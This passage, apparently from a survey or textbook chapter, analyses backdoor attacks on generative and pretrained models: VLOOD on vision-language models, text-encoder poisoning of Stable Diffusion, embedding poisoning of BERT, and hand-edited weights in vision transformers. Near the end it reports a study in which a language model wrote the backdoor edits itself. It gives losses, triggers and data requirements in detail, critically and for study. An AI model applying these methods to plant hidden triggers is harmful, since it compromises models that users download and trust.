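Nearly all the attacks described so far were on classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A generative model builds its output from many parts. A captioning model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the picture and on the tokens it has already written. For a picture $x$ and a reference caption with tokens $o_1,\dots,o_n$, the ordinary training loss is the average cross-entropy over the tokens:

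$$\mathcal{L}_{LM}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_\theta\big(o_i\mid o_1,\dots,o_{i-1},\,x\big)$$

Small errors therefore add up. If an altered model keeps each word of a ten-word caption with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it reproduces the whole caption only about 60% of the time. One changed word can also change the words that follow it.

The triggered output can be just as hard to produce. Lv and colleagues' captioning model gave every triggered picture the same sentence, so the caption didn't have to match the picture. An attacker who wants a triggered caption to look normal must change one part of it and keep the rest accurate.

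### The data and losses in VLOOD

*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes VLOOD, an attack with this harder goal. Vision-language models take a picture and usually some text, and write text in reply. VLOOD makes such a model insert the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into an otherwise accurate caption or answer. The attacker has the finished model but not the data used to train it.

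The attacker collects 3,000 public picture-text pairs and makes a poisoned copy of each, with a 20-pixel-wide patch of noise at a random place in the picture and the phrase in the text. The main experiments attack BLIP-2, which connects an image encoder to a language model through a smaller network called an adapter. Before each attack, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the adapter on clean data for the victim's task. The attacker does not have this data.

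VLOOD adds two losses to the ordinary one. The first is a distillation loss on clean pictures. At every position in the text, it compares the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each possible token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the original model's probability for token $k$ and $q_k$ is the altered model's. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

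The consistency loss applies to triggered pictures. It equals $1/(1+e^{-S})$, where $S$ is the average distance between the embeddings of the tokens that the model predicts and those in the poisoned caption, which contains both the description and the phrase. Since $S$ can't be negative, the loss lies between 0.5 and 1. Its slope shrinks quickly as $S$ grows and is below 0.0001 at $S=10$, so the loss can guide training only when the predictions are already fairly close to the poisoned caption.

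A weight $\lambda$, which changes during training, divides the emphasis between the two kinds of picture:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\big(\mathcal{L}_{LM}^{\text{clean}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}}\big)+\lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{LM}^{\text{triggered}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{consist}}\big)$$

After each pass over the data, $\lambda$ rises by the model's score on clean examples minus its score on triggered ones, so better performance on clean pictures shifts the emphasis to the trigger, much as in Lv and colleagues' rule. (Lyu and colleagues describe the score partly as a cross-entropy, but the rule works only if a higher score means better performance.) In the main experiments $\lambda$ appears to start at 1, so training begins with the triggered examples alone.

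### What each part contributes

Lyu and colleagues tested the parts separately on Flickr8k, a dataset of captioned photographs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures whose caption contains the phrase. A normal model would never write this phrase by chance, so the rate needs no correction for a target class. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches several human-written ones, giving more weight to informative words. The researchers removed the phrase from the captions of triggered pictures before scoring them. The original model scored 113.5.

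| Training | Phrase in clean captions, % | CIDEr, clean | Phrase in triggered captions, % | CIDEr, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 62.7 | 111.9 | 99.9 | 111.4 |
| With distillation | 0.0 | 114.0 | 0.0 | 111.6 |
| With consistency loss | 85.2 | 107.6 | 99.9 | 109.5 |
| With changing weights | 0.0 | 104.0 | 99.9 | 109.7 |
| With both added losses, no changing weights | 0.0 | 114.1 | 0.0 | 111.6 |
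| Full method | 0.0 | 115.0 | 99.9 | 110.7 |

With ordinary training, the model learned to produce the phrase but not to limit it to pictures with the patch. Half of the training captions contained the phrase, so a model could lower its loss by making the phrase more likely for every picture, without detecting the patch. Distillation stopped this general increase but also removed the backdoor, and adding the consistency loss did not restore it.

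The changing weights solved the problem without the other two parts, matching the full method's success rate and producing no stray phrases. However, clean captions scored 9.5 CIDEr points lower than the original model's, and the added losses recovered this quality. For an attacker with limited data, distillation therefore helped to preserve the captions, while the balance between clean and triggered examples determined whether the backdoor worked.

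Another experiment makes it less certain how much each loss contributes. Lyu and colleagues replaced both added losses with second copies of the ordinary loss. According to the formula, this only doubles the loss used in the "changing weights" row, so the results should be nearly the same. But the phrase appeared in 98.5% of clean captions instead of none. The replacement runs may have used fixed weights, which would explain the difference.

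### Captioning and question answering

The next table compares VLOOD with three other attacks on BLIP-2. Blended, from the 2017 paper on targeted data poisoning, lays a faint picture over the whole image. AnyDoor, a 2024 attack on vision-language models, puts patches in the image's four corners. Each cell gives the score on clean inputs, then on triggered ones. The score is CIDEr for captions (Flickr8k, Flickr30k and COCO) and agreement with human answers, out of 100, for questions about pictures (OK-VQA and VQAv2).

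| Model | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO | OK-VQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 113.5 / – | 95.2 / – | 134.7 / – | 45.0 / – | 66.1 / – |
| *BadNets* | 50.0 / 109.6 | 46.2 / 87.6 | 120.4 / 114.1 | 37.4 / 41.2 | 57.4 / 54.4 |
| Blended | 105.1 / 6.9 | 85.5 / 7.3 | 125.6 / 3.4 | 40.3 / 19.6 | 52.4 / 34.5 |
| AnyDoor | 57.6 / 107.7 | 44.2 / 88.0 | 120.5 / 113.6 | 38.9 / 40.7 | 59.5 / 54.8 |
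| VLOOD | 115.0 / 110.7 | 93.0 / 90.7 | 135.1 / 122.1 | 39.4 / 43.1 | 60.9 / 56.6 |

All four attacks had success rates above 97% on every dataset, so making the trigger work was again the easy part. VLOOD's main advantage in captioning was on clean pictures, where its scores stayed within about two points of the original model's. Its lead over *BadNets* on triggered pictures was only about one point on Flickr8k, three on Flickr30k and eight on COCO.

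The *BadNets* results may make the ordinary loss look worse than it is. *BadNets* scored 50.0 on clean Flickr8k pictures, while the ordinary loss in the previous table scored 111.9 on the same dataset. Both runs used a small patch as the trigger and left out VLOOD's additions, but the *BadNets* patch was a white square in a fixed corner. The *BadNets* model also never wrote the phrase on clean pictures, while the model in the previous table wrote it on most of them. Because the same basic method failed in such different ways, it is hard to attribute the whole difference between *BadNets* and VLOOD to VLOOD's losses.

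Blended's very low scores on triggered captions also need careful interpretation. Shadowcast, another attack in the comparison, had identical triggered scores on both Flickr datasets, which suggests that both models gave every triggered picture the same text. An attacker who doesn't need an accurate caption would count that as success.

Performance on question answering was harder to preserve. VLOOD lowered scores on clean questions by 5.6 points on OK-VQA and 5.2 on VQAv2, enough for a victim with a test set to notice. The backdoored model also inserted the phrase into 2.1% of its answers to clean questions on OK-VQA and 0.7% on VQAv2.

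More data didn't always help. On Flickr8k, clean CIDEr rose from 110.3 with 1,000 pairs to 115.0 with 3,000, then fell to 106.1 with 5,000, while the success rate stayed at 99.9%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused the drop. They measured CIDEr on the victim's task, so an attacker without task data would not know that 3,000 was the best choice.

### What "out-of-distribution" means

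Data is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different statistical source than the data a model was trained on, whether the difference is small or large. In VLOOD's experiments, the attacker trained on COCO when the victim's task was Flickr8k or Flickr30k, and on Flickr8k when the victim's task was COCO. For question answering, the attacker trained on OK-VQA when the victim's task was VQAv2, and vice versa.

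All of these are proxy data. The attacker's pictures come with the same kind of text that the victim's model produces, which corresponds to domain shift on Yang and colleagues' scale. VLOOD therefore doesn't show that photographs of animals would work for a model that describes X-rays. It also doesn't show that an attacker could succeed with pictures alone, because both the ordinary loss and the consistency loss require a reference text for every picture.

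*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation that includes VLOOD, describes the attack as working without direct access to the original training data. This description is more precise than "out-of-distribution" because it specifies what the attacker lacks, without implying how unusual the replacement data is.

The experiments also don't measure how much worse VLOOD performs with a proxy, because the comparisons above include no results for VLOOD with the victim's own data. The four-point gap between VLOOD's clean and triggered captions on Flickr8k, for instance, could come from the change of dataset or from the backdoor.

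Later work on vision-language models has often made other assumptions. The benchmark *BackdoorVLM* (2025) builds poisoned examples from 1,000 dialogues in LLaVA-Instruct-158K, a dataset made for training LLaVA models. An attacker who does this against a LLaVA model has close to full knowledge of the training data. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) criticizes most existing attacks for needing access to the model's internals or a changed training objective. VLOOD needs both, so an attacker who only supplies data to the victim can't use it.

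### General captions and a frozen text encoder

An attacker can avoid much of the difficulty of generation by changing the part of the model that processes the input. In an image generator such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the user's description (the prompt) into an embedding, which guides a diffusion model as it turns random noise into a picture. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, fine-tuned only the text encoder.

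Their attacker has the original encoder and a small collection of text, but neither the encoder's training data nor any knowledge of the system in which the victim will use it. They assume that the victim uses the encoder without further fine-tuning, as most applications do. A frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, acts as the teacher for the altered encoder $E$:

$$\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(E_0(w),\,E(w)\big)\;+\;\beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}d\big(E_0(y_t),\,E(T(v))\big)$$

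The distance $d$ is negative cosine similarity. The left term is a distillation loss on clean prompts $X'$. In the right term, $y_t$ is a target prompt, such as "A photo of Rick Astley dancing", and $T$ adds the trigger to an ordinary prompt, for example by replacing the Latin letter o with its Cyrillic lookalike. The altered encoder learns to map "a boat on a lake" with the trigger to the original encoder's embedding of the target prompt.

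The original encoder thus supplies the targets for both terms, so the attacker needs no pictures. The diffusion model can already draw coherent pictures, so the attacker leaves it unchanged and only changes the description it receives. The attack therefore can't make the model draw anything it couldn't draw before.

The researchers say that any English text works, and they compared two sources. LAION-Aesthetics contains descriptions of pictures from the web, and COCO contains captions written for photographs. All tests used other COCO captions. The table gives average results for five target prompts. Target similarity compares the embeddings of triggered prompts with the target's embedding, and clean similarity compares the two encoders on ordinary prompts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the statistical difference between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. The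 last column shows how well the encoder classifies photographs by matching them with class names.

| Encoder | Target similarity | Clean similarity | FID | Classification accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82 |
| Altered with LAION text | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24 |
| Altered with COCO text | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.68 | 69.01 |
| Altered with LAION text, no distillation | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21 |

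Using text from the same source as the test gave the attacker no advantage. The distillation loss was essential, because without it the encoder mapped almost everything towards the target. This evidence does not fully support the claim about any English text, since both sources consist of descriptions of pictures. News articles or computer code might preserve the encoder less well.

Struppek and colleagues didn't report an attack success rate because a prompt has no single correct picture. For example, a picture may show Rick Astley and still contain the boat. They measured similarity instead. One of their scores, for how alike the embeddings of different triggered prompts become, rose from 0.39 to about 102. They call it a z-score, but they divide by the variance rather than the standard deviation, so 102 doesn't mean 102 standard deviations.

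### Generators with several text encoders

Newer image generators combine several text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same two losses to Stable Diffusion 3, whose three encoders are CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and T5-XXL, which is larger than both together. The attacker again had only public captions from LAION, and trained each encoder separately. The paper used other models to check whether each generated image met the attacker's goal.

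| Attacker's goal | Encoders needed | Success rate, % | All three encoders, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole picture | All three | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Replace a dog with another object | CLIP-G | 100 | 100 |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6 | 100 |
| Change an action, such as pointing to touching | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76 | 76 |

The attacker needed the same data as for the older model but had to alter more of the system for some goals. Altering only the two CLIP encoders replaced the whole picture in only 70% of cases, because the unaltered T5-XXL still passed on the user's real description. For the object attack, altering CLIP-G alone was enough, so the backdoor would work even if the victim got the other two encoders from a trusted source. Actions were the hardest to change, and altering the third encoder made no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diffusion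 model itself does much of the arranging of people and objects.

Clean performance changed little. The attack that replaces the whole picture raised FID from 24.46 to 25.99. The other attacks in the table, with only the encoders they needed, kept FID within half a point of the original.

### Damage that general captions miss

These averages can hide worse results on a few kinds of prompt. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, repeated Struppek and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "black and white photo" as the target style, then tested prompts without the trigger. When a user asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the altered model could return one in colour.

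One test used 120 prompts for black-and-white pictures, worded in various ways, and 120 prompts with neutral words such as "photo". On average, the embeddings of the black-and-white prompts had moved 9.4 times as far from the original encoder's as those of the neutral prompts. The pictures generated from the black-and-white prompts also matched them less well. Some similarity scores fell by 0.10, and a typical score is about 0.30. The results for the neutral prompts hardly changed.

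A general test set would barely show this. If one prompt in 200 asked for the target style and each of those lost 0.10, the average would fall by only 0.0005. The distillation loss has the same weakness, since it is also an average over general captions. Chen and Zhu think the two losses keep the target description's embedding roughly fixed while pulling those of triggered prompts towards it, which distorts the embeddings of similar descriptions. As with the substitute pictures in the previous section, matching the original model on auxiliary data preserves its behaviour only on inputs that the data covers well.

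The effect depends on the target. For a blurred style, the related prompts moved 3.2 times as far as neutral ones. For a dog, they moved only 1.5 times as far, and the match between pictures and prompts showed no significant difference ($p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu's figures give little support to their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog prompts. At the fifth percentile, similarity fell by 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the first percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse.

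## Changing few parameters to need less data

The backdoored text encoder that Chen and Zhu tested also mishandled some prompts without the trigger, because those prompts pass through the same parameters as triggered ones. An attacker can limit such damage by changing only parameters that normal inputs hardly use. These changes disturb little normal behaviour, so the attacker needs little or no clean data to preserve it. The attacker must instead know enough about the model to find those parameters.

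Suppose the attacker changes a set $U$ of parameters, each by a small amount $\Delta\theta_i$. The output for a clean input $x$ changes by roughly

$$\sum_{i\in U}\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\Delta\theta_i.$$

Most of the attacks described so far use clean examples or a distillation loss to find parameter changes whose effects on normal inputs add up to a small total. The attacker doesn't need examples to keep that total small if every derivative in the sum is zero for normal inputs.

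A backdoor's effect depends on which parameters the attacker changes, as well as how many. *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* (2021) cites a 2018 finding that changing fewer parameters alters a network's behaviour much less. But in *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024), *BadNets* and two other attacks had low success rates and reduced clean accuracy when they could change only the layers after a frozen encoder. Confining the attacks to those layers did not protect normal inputs, because every input passes through them.

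### Training one word's embedding

Language models have some parameters that most inputs don't use. A model looks up a word's embedding only when the word appears in the text, so the embedding of a rare string such as "cf" has no effect on a review that doesn't contain it. Embedding poisoning, the attack Yang and colleagues proposed, changes only this embedding. In the standard version of BERT, that is 768 of about 110 million parameters.

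The attacker starts with a finished classifier, a rare trigger word and some text. The text can come from the victim's task, from a proxy dataset or, in the data-free version, from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each step of training, the attacker takes a batch of passages, inserts the trigger at random positions and gives every passage the target label. The attacker then adjusts the trigger's embedding $e$ to lower the loss and rescales it to its original length. Over a set of texts $G$, the attack solves

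$$\min_{e}\;\sum_{x\in G}\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta,e}(T(x)),\,y_t\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert e\rVert=\lVert e_0\rVert,$$

where $e_0$ is the original embedding and $\theta$ stands for all the other parameters, which stay fixed. (Embedding surgery also replaces the trigger's embedding, but RIPPLe then trains the rest of the model too.)

This objective has no clean term and doesn't need one, because for any text without the trigger, the altered model does exactly the same calculation as the original, whatever text the attacker trained on. The attacker therefore needs data only to teach the model the trigger.

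The table gives attack success rates in per cent for models that the victim uses without further training. As before, the rates exclude inputs that already belong to the target class. Clean accuracy after the attack was the same for every source of data.

| Model's task | Clean accuracy, before → after | Task data | Proxy data | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.55 → 92.55 | 100 | 100 (IMDb), 100 (Amazon) | 100 |
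| IMDb | 93.58 → 93.57 | 99.24 | 95.86 (SST-2), 98.74 (Amazon) | 98.61 |
| Amazon | 97.03 → 97.00 | 100 | 73.11 (SST-2), 99.98 (IMDb) | 99.94 |
| QNLI | 91.56 → 91.56 | 100 | 100 (QQP) | 100 |
| QQP | 91.41 → 91.38 | 100 | 100 (QNLI) | 100 |

The IMDb model lost 0.01 points on clean reviews here, whereas it dropped to chance when the same researchers fine-tuned all the parameters on Wikipedia text. The small loss arises because only texts that happen to contain the trigger can get a different answer. On Amazon, the loss of 0.03 points amounts to about 120 of the 400,000 test reviews.

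Wikipedia text also worked better than some proxy data for training the trigger. Against the Amazon model, the attack succeeded 73.11% of the time with short film reviews from SST-2 and 99.94% of the time with Wikipedia text. The difference probably comes from length again, since Amazon's reviews are about eight times as long as SST-2's training texts. An attacker can cut Wikipedia passages to any length, and Yang and colleagues used 300 words for reviews and 100 for sentence pairs. Passages of fewer than 50 words worked well against SST-2 but poorly against IMDb and Amazon, where passages of more than 200 words succeeded over 90% of the time. The attacker therefore needs at most a rough idea of how long the victim's texts are.

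One model can also hold several backdoors, because each trigger has its own embedding. Yang and colleagues planted five in a model that sorts film reviews into five grades, with one trigger per grade. All five worked nearly every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 54.59%. The 2023 attack by Lv, Yue and colleagues, whose triggers share parameters, worked much less well with only three backdoors.

### What the theorem proves

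Yang and colleagues justify the use of general text with what they call the Data-Free Attacking Theorem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all possible word sequences and $D$ the texts of the victim's task. If adding the trigger to any sequence in $\mathcal{S}$ produces the target label, then adding it to any text in $D$ does too:

$$f(T(x))=y_t\ \text{ for all } x\in\mathcal{S}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(T(z))=y_t\ \text{ for all } z\in D$$

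The theorem is true because $D$ is part of $\mathcal{S}$, so whatever holds on all of $\mathcal{S}$ also holds on $D$. The hard part is showing that something holds on all of $\mathcal{S}$, and training on a sample can't do that. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about $6\times10^{44}$ ten-word sequences, and the attacker trains on 20,000 passages.

The premise that the trigger produces the target label in any word sequence was false for some of the models. The IMDb backdoor trained on Wikipedia failed on 1.39% of triggered reviews, and a single failure is enough to refute the premise. The experiments with short passages show the same problem, since an embedding that works on sequences of one length may fail on longer ones.

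More testing on Wikipedia would not show that the backdoor works on film reviews. If it worked on 20,000 new Wikipedia passages without a failure, we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.015% of such passages, but only of those drawn from Wikipedia in the same way. The evidence that data-free embedding poisoning works on other text is therefore its measured success on five tasks. The guarantee about clean inputs is much stronger, because it follows from how the model looks up words and holds for any input without the trigger.

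### After the victim's fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning hardly changes a rare word's embedding, but it does change the other parameters. The backdoor keeps working only if those parameters still process the embedding in much the same way.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 100% when the victim fine-tuned on SST-2, whether the attacker had used SST-2 or IMDb. When the victim fine-tuned on IMDb, the rate was 98.84% if the attacker had used IMDb and 98.33% if the attacker had used SST-2. Plain poisoning had mostly failed in that last combination. Clean accuracy was at most 0.23 points lower than in a model without a backdoor, so the attack avoided the drop in accuracy that RIPPLe caused on IMDb.

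These results cover only attackers with task data or proxy data, and only victims who stay with film reviews.

### Drawing a transformer's attention

Image models have no direct equivalent of a rare word's embedding, because every picture supplies a value for every pixel, so an attacker has to limit the damage in another way. Lv, Ma and colleagues (2021) attacked vision transformers in *DBIA*. These models divide a picture into patches and, in each layer, use attention to calculate how much weight to give each patch when combining their information.

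The attacker has the trained model but no data related to its task. For the ImageNet models, the researchers used 2,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10 as substitute data. For the CIFAR-10 models, they used 2,000 pictures from CIFAR-100. These are closer to proxy data, although the researchers excluded any picture that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class.

They first compute a trigger that attracts the model's attention. The model stays fixed while they adjust the pixels of a square patch $t$ that covers 4.59% of the picture:

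$$\min_t\;\sum_{x\in S}\big\lVert A(T_t(x))-M\big\rVert^2$$

Here $T_t$ adds the patch to a substitute picture, and $A$ is the attention map of one of the model's layers, usually the last. $M$ is the desired map, which is 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. If the model's attention to the background is low, it should matter less that the background is unrelated to the task.

DBIA then adds the trigger to every substitute picture, labels them all with the target class ("matchstick" for ImageNet) and trains the model on them. With no clean pictures in the data, a model that outputs "matchstick" for every input has no loss, so training does not favour a model that detects the trigger. *BadNets* prevents the model from ignoring the trigger in this way by including correctly labelled clean examples, and the group's 2023 attack does so by using the original model's outputs. DBIA uses neither,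 so it protects performance on clean pictures only by limiting which parameters can change and by how much.

In DBIA, the attacker trains only selected neurons in the linear layers after the attention mechanism, changing at most 6% of the model's parameters. No parameter may change by more than twice its original size, a loose limit that lets a weight of 1 end up anywhere between −1 and 3. The attacker selects the neurons with the largest total weights because these have the most influence on the output. This helps to teach the trigger, but normal inputs may depend heavily on the same neurons, since the selection does not exclude neurons that normal inputs use.

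The table gives accuracy and success rates in per cent. DeiT and Swin are two other vision transformers.

| Task and model | Clean accuracy, before → after | Success on substitute pictures | Success on task pictures | Share of parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 80.90 → 78.75 | 99.98 | 79.25 | 2.68 |
| ImageNet, DeiT | 82.72 → 81.57 | 100 | 97.38 | 2.01 |
| ImageNet, Swin | 82.36 → 81.10 | 99.15 | 98.20 | 0.03 |
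| CIFAR-10, ViT | 99.35 → 96.64 | 100 | 99.94 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT | 97.82 → 96.12 | 100 | 99.90 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin | 98.40 → 95.52 | 99.06 | 73.37 | 5.90 |

(For Swin on ImageNet, the paper's text gives the share as 0.30% instead of 0.03%.)

The restriction kept accuracy on clean images from collapsing, but it still fell noticeably. ViT's error rate on clean CIFAR-10 images rose about fivefold, from 0.65% to 3.36%, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 2.15 points. In the group's later comparison, their 2023 method reduced ViT's accuracy much less, which suggests that using the original model's outputs preserves clean accuracy better than restricting parameter changes does.

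The attacker also can't tell how well the backdoor will work. Training stopped once the success rate on substitute pictures passed 99%, but two of the six models had success rates below 80% on pictures from the real task. How much attention the trigger draws doesn't predict this gap. On ImageNet, the trigger drew 7.2 times as much attention as the background in ViT and 1.38 times as much in Swin, yet the backdoor worked far better in Swin.

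DBIA failed on convolutional networks, an older type of image model that slides small filters across the picture. The success rate was 33.65% on ResNet-50 and 33.20% on VGG19, while clean accuracy fell from 73.90% to 61.55% on ResNet-50 and by 18 points on VGG19. Lv and colleagues attribute this to poorer attention maps, since they had to estimate attention in these networks with a different method. Their 2023 method planted a working backdoor in the similar VGG16 network using pictures of faces, so substitute data is not the obstacle.

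### Editing weights without fine-tuning

DBIA still uses example pictures to calculate how the parameters should change. An attacker who understands the model well enough can choose the new values directly, without any fine-tuning. Cao et al.'s DFBA attack does this by turning a few existing neurons into a detector for the trigger. Guo and colleagues leave the existing weights unchanged and insert a lookup table. In *Pruning and Malicious Injection*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) replace part of a transformer with a small detector that they train separately.

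All three attacks need white-box access and the ability to republish the altered model. The table lists their other requirements and the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Attack | Data and knowledge | What changes | Change in clean accuracy | What keeps clean predictions safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao et al. | No data; the range of valid pixel values | One neuron in each layer before the output, and some output weights | −0.02 to −2.68 | No clean picture comes too close to the trigger |
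| Guo and colleagues | One picture from the target class | Nothing existing; adds a lookup table | 0 with a grey trigger, up to −1.88 with a white one | No clean patch matches the stored trigger |
| Zhao and colleagues | Task data to choose which part to replace | One attention head in every layer, the layer normalisation and some output weights | +4.18 to −10.7 | The detector adds nothing to the output for clean inputs |

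### A detector made from existing neurons

The attack by Cao et al. starts with one neuron in the first layer, which becomes a switch. The attacker sets its weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger's area. Inside the area, the neuron keeps its trained weights, and the attacker chooses the trigger to suit them. Each pixel takes its highest possible value where the weight is positive and its lowest where the weight is negative, so no other picture can make the neuron respond more strongly. Finally, the attacker sets the neuron's bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, so that the trigger produces a small positive output $\lambda$. For any picture $x$, the switch's output is then

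$$s(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda-\sum_{n\in R}\big|w_n(x_n-\delta_n)\big|\Big),$$

where $R$ is the trigger's area, $w_n$ the weight for pixel $n$ and $\delta_n$ the trigger's value there. Any departure from the trigger lowers the output, and a large enough departure turns the switch off.

For example, suppose a trigger has two pixels with weights 0.5 and −0.8, pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda=0.1$. The trigger is $(1,0)$. A picture with pixels $(0.9,\,0.1)$ has a weighted difference from the trigger of $0.05+0.08=0.13$, which is more than $\lambda$, so the switch stays off. For a picture with $(0.95,\,0.05)$, the difference is $0.065$, which is less than $\lambda$, so the switch outputs $0.035$ even though nobody added the trigger.

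One neuron in each later layer passes the signal on and amplifies it. In the output layer, the signal raises the score of the target class and lowers all the others. The attacker needs no examples to teach the model the trigger, because the formula determines how the model responds to it. The success rate was 100% on all ten combinations of model and dataset, and editing a model took less than a second without a GPU.

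Cao et al. prove that whenever the switch is off, the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original model with the chosen neurons removed. The proof doesn't cover how well this pruned model performs. Cao et al. expect it to perform well because it lacks only one neuron per layer, but its performance has to be measured.

Cao et al. ran 185,260 tests with clean pictures across all ten combinations, and the switch came on in only one, so almost all of the lost accuracy comes from the missing neurons. On ImageNet, the switch never came on, yet ResNet-50 lost 2.62 points and ResNet-101 lost 2.68. The attacker chooses the neurons at random, and Cao et al. suspect that this matters more on a complex task. An attacker with some task data could reduce this loss by testing which neurons the model can best do without.

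The claim that clean pictures rarely turn the switch on also depends on assumptions. If the pixels are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and every weight in the trigger's area has a size of at least $\alpha$, the probability that a random picture turns it on is at most

$$\frac{(2\lambda/\alpha)^{k}}{k!}$$

for a trigger of $k$ pixels. With $\lambda=\alpha=1$ and 16 pixels, this is about 3 in a billion. But if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the smallest weight is 0.01, the bound is far above 1 and guarantees nothing. Real pictures don't have independent pixels either, so the count of clean test pictures is better evidence than the formula. The same condition, that an input leaves the switch off, underlies Cao et al.'s claims about resisting defences.

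Cao et al. compared DFBA, which uses no data, with a 2022 attack by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin that also edits weights by hand but uses clean samples as a guide. DFBA did better on handwritten digits. It had a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 95.51%, while the earlier attack, given 10,000 training images, reached 94.59% and 95.29%.

DFBA is designed for networks whose neurons output zero when their summed input is negative, and Cao et al. left transformers to future work. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) backdoors a vision transformer by rewriting its weights, which takes milliseconds. Under its threat model, the attacker uses no training, validation, substitute or synthetic data, runs no optimisation and leaves the architecture unchanged.

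### Lookup tables and replaced attention heads

The lookup table that Guo and colleagues insert acts only when the patch at one position in the picture is similar enough to the stored trigger. Clean accuracy therefore depends on how often an ordinary picture has a matching patch there.

Guo and colleagues tested this with two triggers on nine combinations of model and dataset. A plain grey square didn't reduce accuracy on any of them. A white square reduced it by up to 1.88 points, because some ordinary pictures are pure white in the corner where the square goes. (The paper gives a loss of 1.99 points for one model, but the accuracies it lists for that model differ by only 1.19.) As in embedding poisoning, the trigger has to be something that normal inputs don't contain. The main text gives these measurements as evidence for the attack but no proof.

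Each layer of a transformer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, in parallel, and the model can often work without one of them. Zhao and colleagues exploit this by replacing one head in every layer of the victim's model with a trigger detector. The detector is a tiny transformer with a single head, which the attacker first trains to output 0 for clean inputs and a positive number $a$ for triggered ones. Its output goes only to the target class. The attacker has to train the detector but doesn't have to retrain the victim's model.

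Training the detector requires hardly any task data. When it was trained on 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the attack on ViT had a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.44%. When it was trained only on traffic signs, the success rate was the same and the clean accuracy was 93.43%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a data-free attack is possible, but their method also uses validation data from the task to decide which head to remove. Removing the best head to remove from ViT lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.97 points, while removing the worst lowered it by 24.37. An attacker without task data would need another way to choose the head.

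Most of the loss in accuracy comes from removing the attention head, and the loss tends to be smaller in models with more heads. On CIFAR-10 with a patch trigger, the ViT with 12 heads per layer lost 5.03 points and the one with 16 lost 0.29. A small BERT model with eight heads lost 10.7 points on SST-2. On traffic signs, all three image models gained 3 to 4 points, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to spare capacity.

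They also offer a proof. Let $p_y$ be the score that the model gives to class $y$ after losing the head. Adding the detector's output $a$ for a triggered input changes only the target's score:

$$\tilde p_{y_t}=p_{y_t}+a,\qquad \tilde p_y=p_y\ \text{ for every other class } y$$

The result depends on the size of the detector's output. To change the label to the target, the output $a$ must be larger than the gap between the target's score and the highest score. If a photograph of Ana scores 9 for Ana and 2 for Ben, the detector must add more than 7 to Ben's score to change the answer to "Ben". For clean inputs, the output must be zero or too small to change the label, which training makes likely but doesn't guarantee. Like Cao et al.'s theorem, the proof compares the altered model with a pruned one, so it gives no bound on the accuracy lost through pruning.

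The remaining condition is that the detector and the other heads do not influence each other. Ordinary layer normalisation would violate this condition because it rescales all the features in a layer together. Zhao and colleagues therefore normalise the detector's features separately from the rest. They describe the architecture as unchanged, but new parameter values alone can't produce this separation. A victim who loaded the altered weights into standard code for the model would not get the model that the proof describes.

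### Leaving the edit to a language model

Editing weights by hand requires a detailed understanding of the victim's architecture, but an attacker may be able to delegate that work. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, could write the edits. GPT-6 Astra had no task data and could not run the victim's model or calculate gradients. The edited models, which included small classifiers of digits and objects, gave the attacker's output for every triggered test input. One pre-trained model's clean accuracy rose from 72.70% to 73.40%, while two models edited after clean fine-tuning lost 0.29 and 0.19 points. The researchers caution that these results show only that such edits are possible, not how often a new request would succeed.

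## Attacking a model whose later task is unknown

An attacker who edits a finished classifier can see which output weights belong to the target class. Many widely downloaded models have no such weights because they are encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The user then adds a part that interprets the representation. Examples include BERT, before someone adapts it for a task, and the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

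### Why an encoder has no label to target

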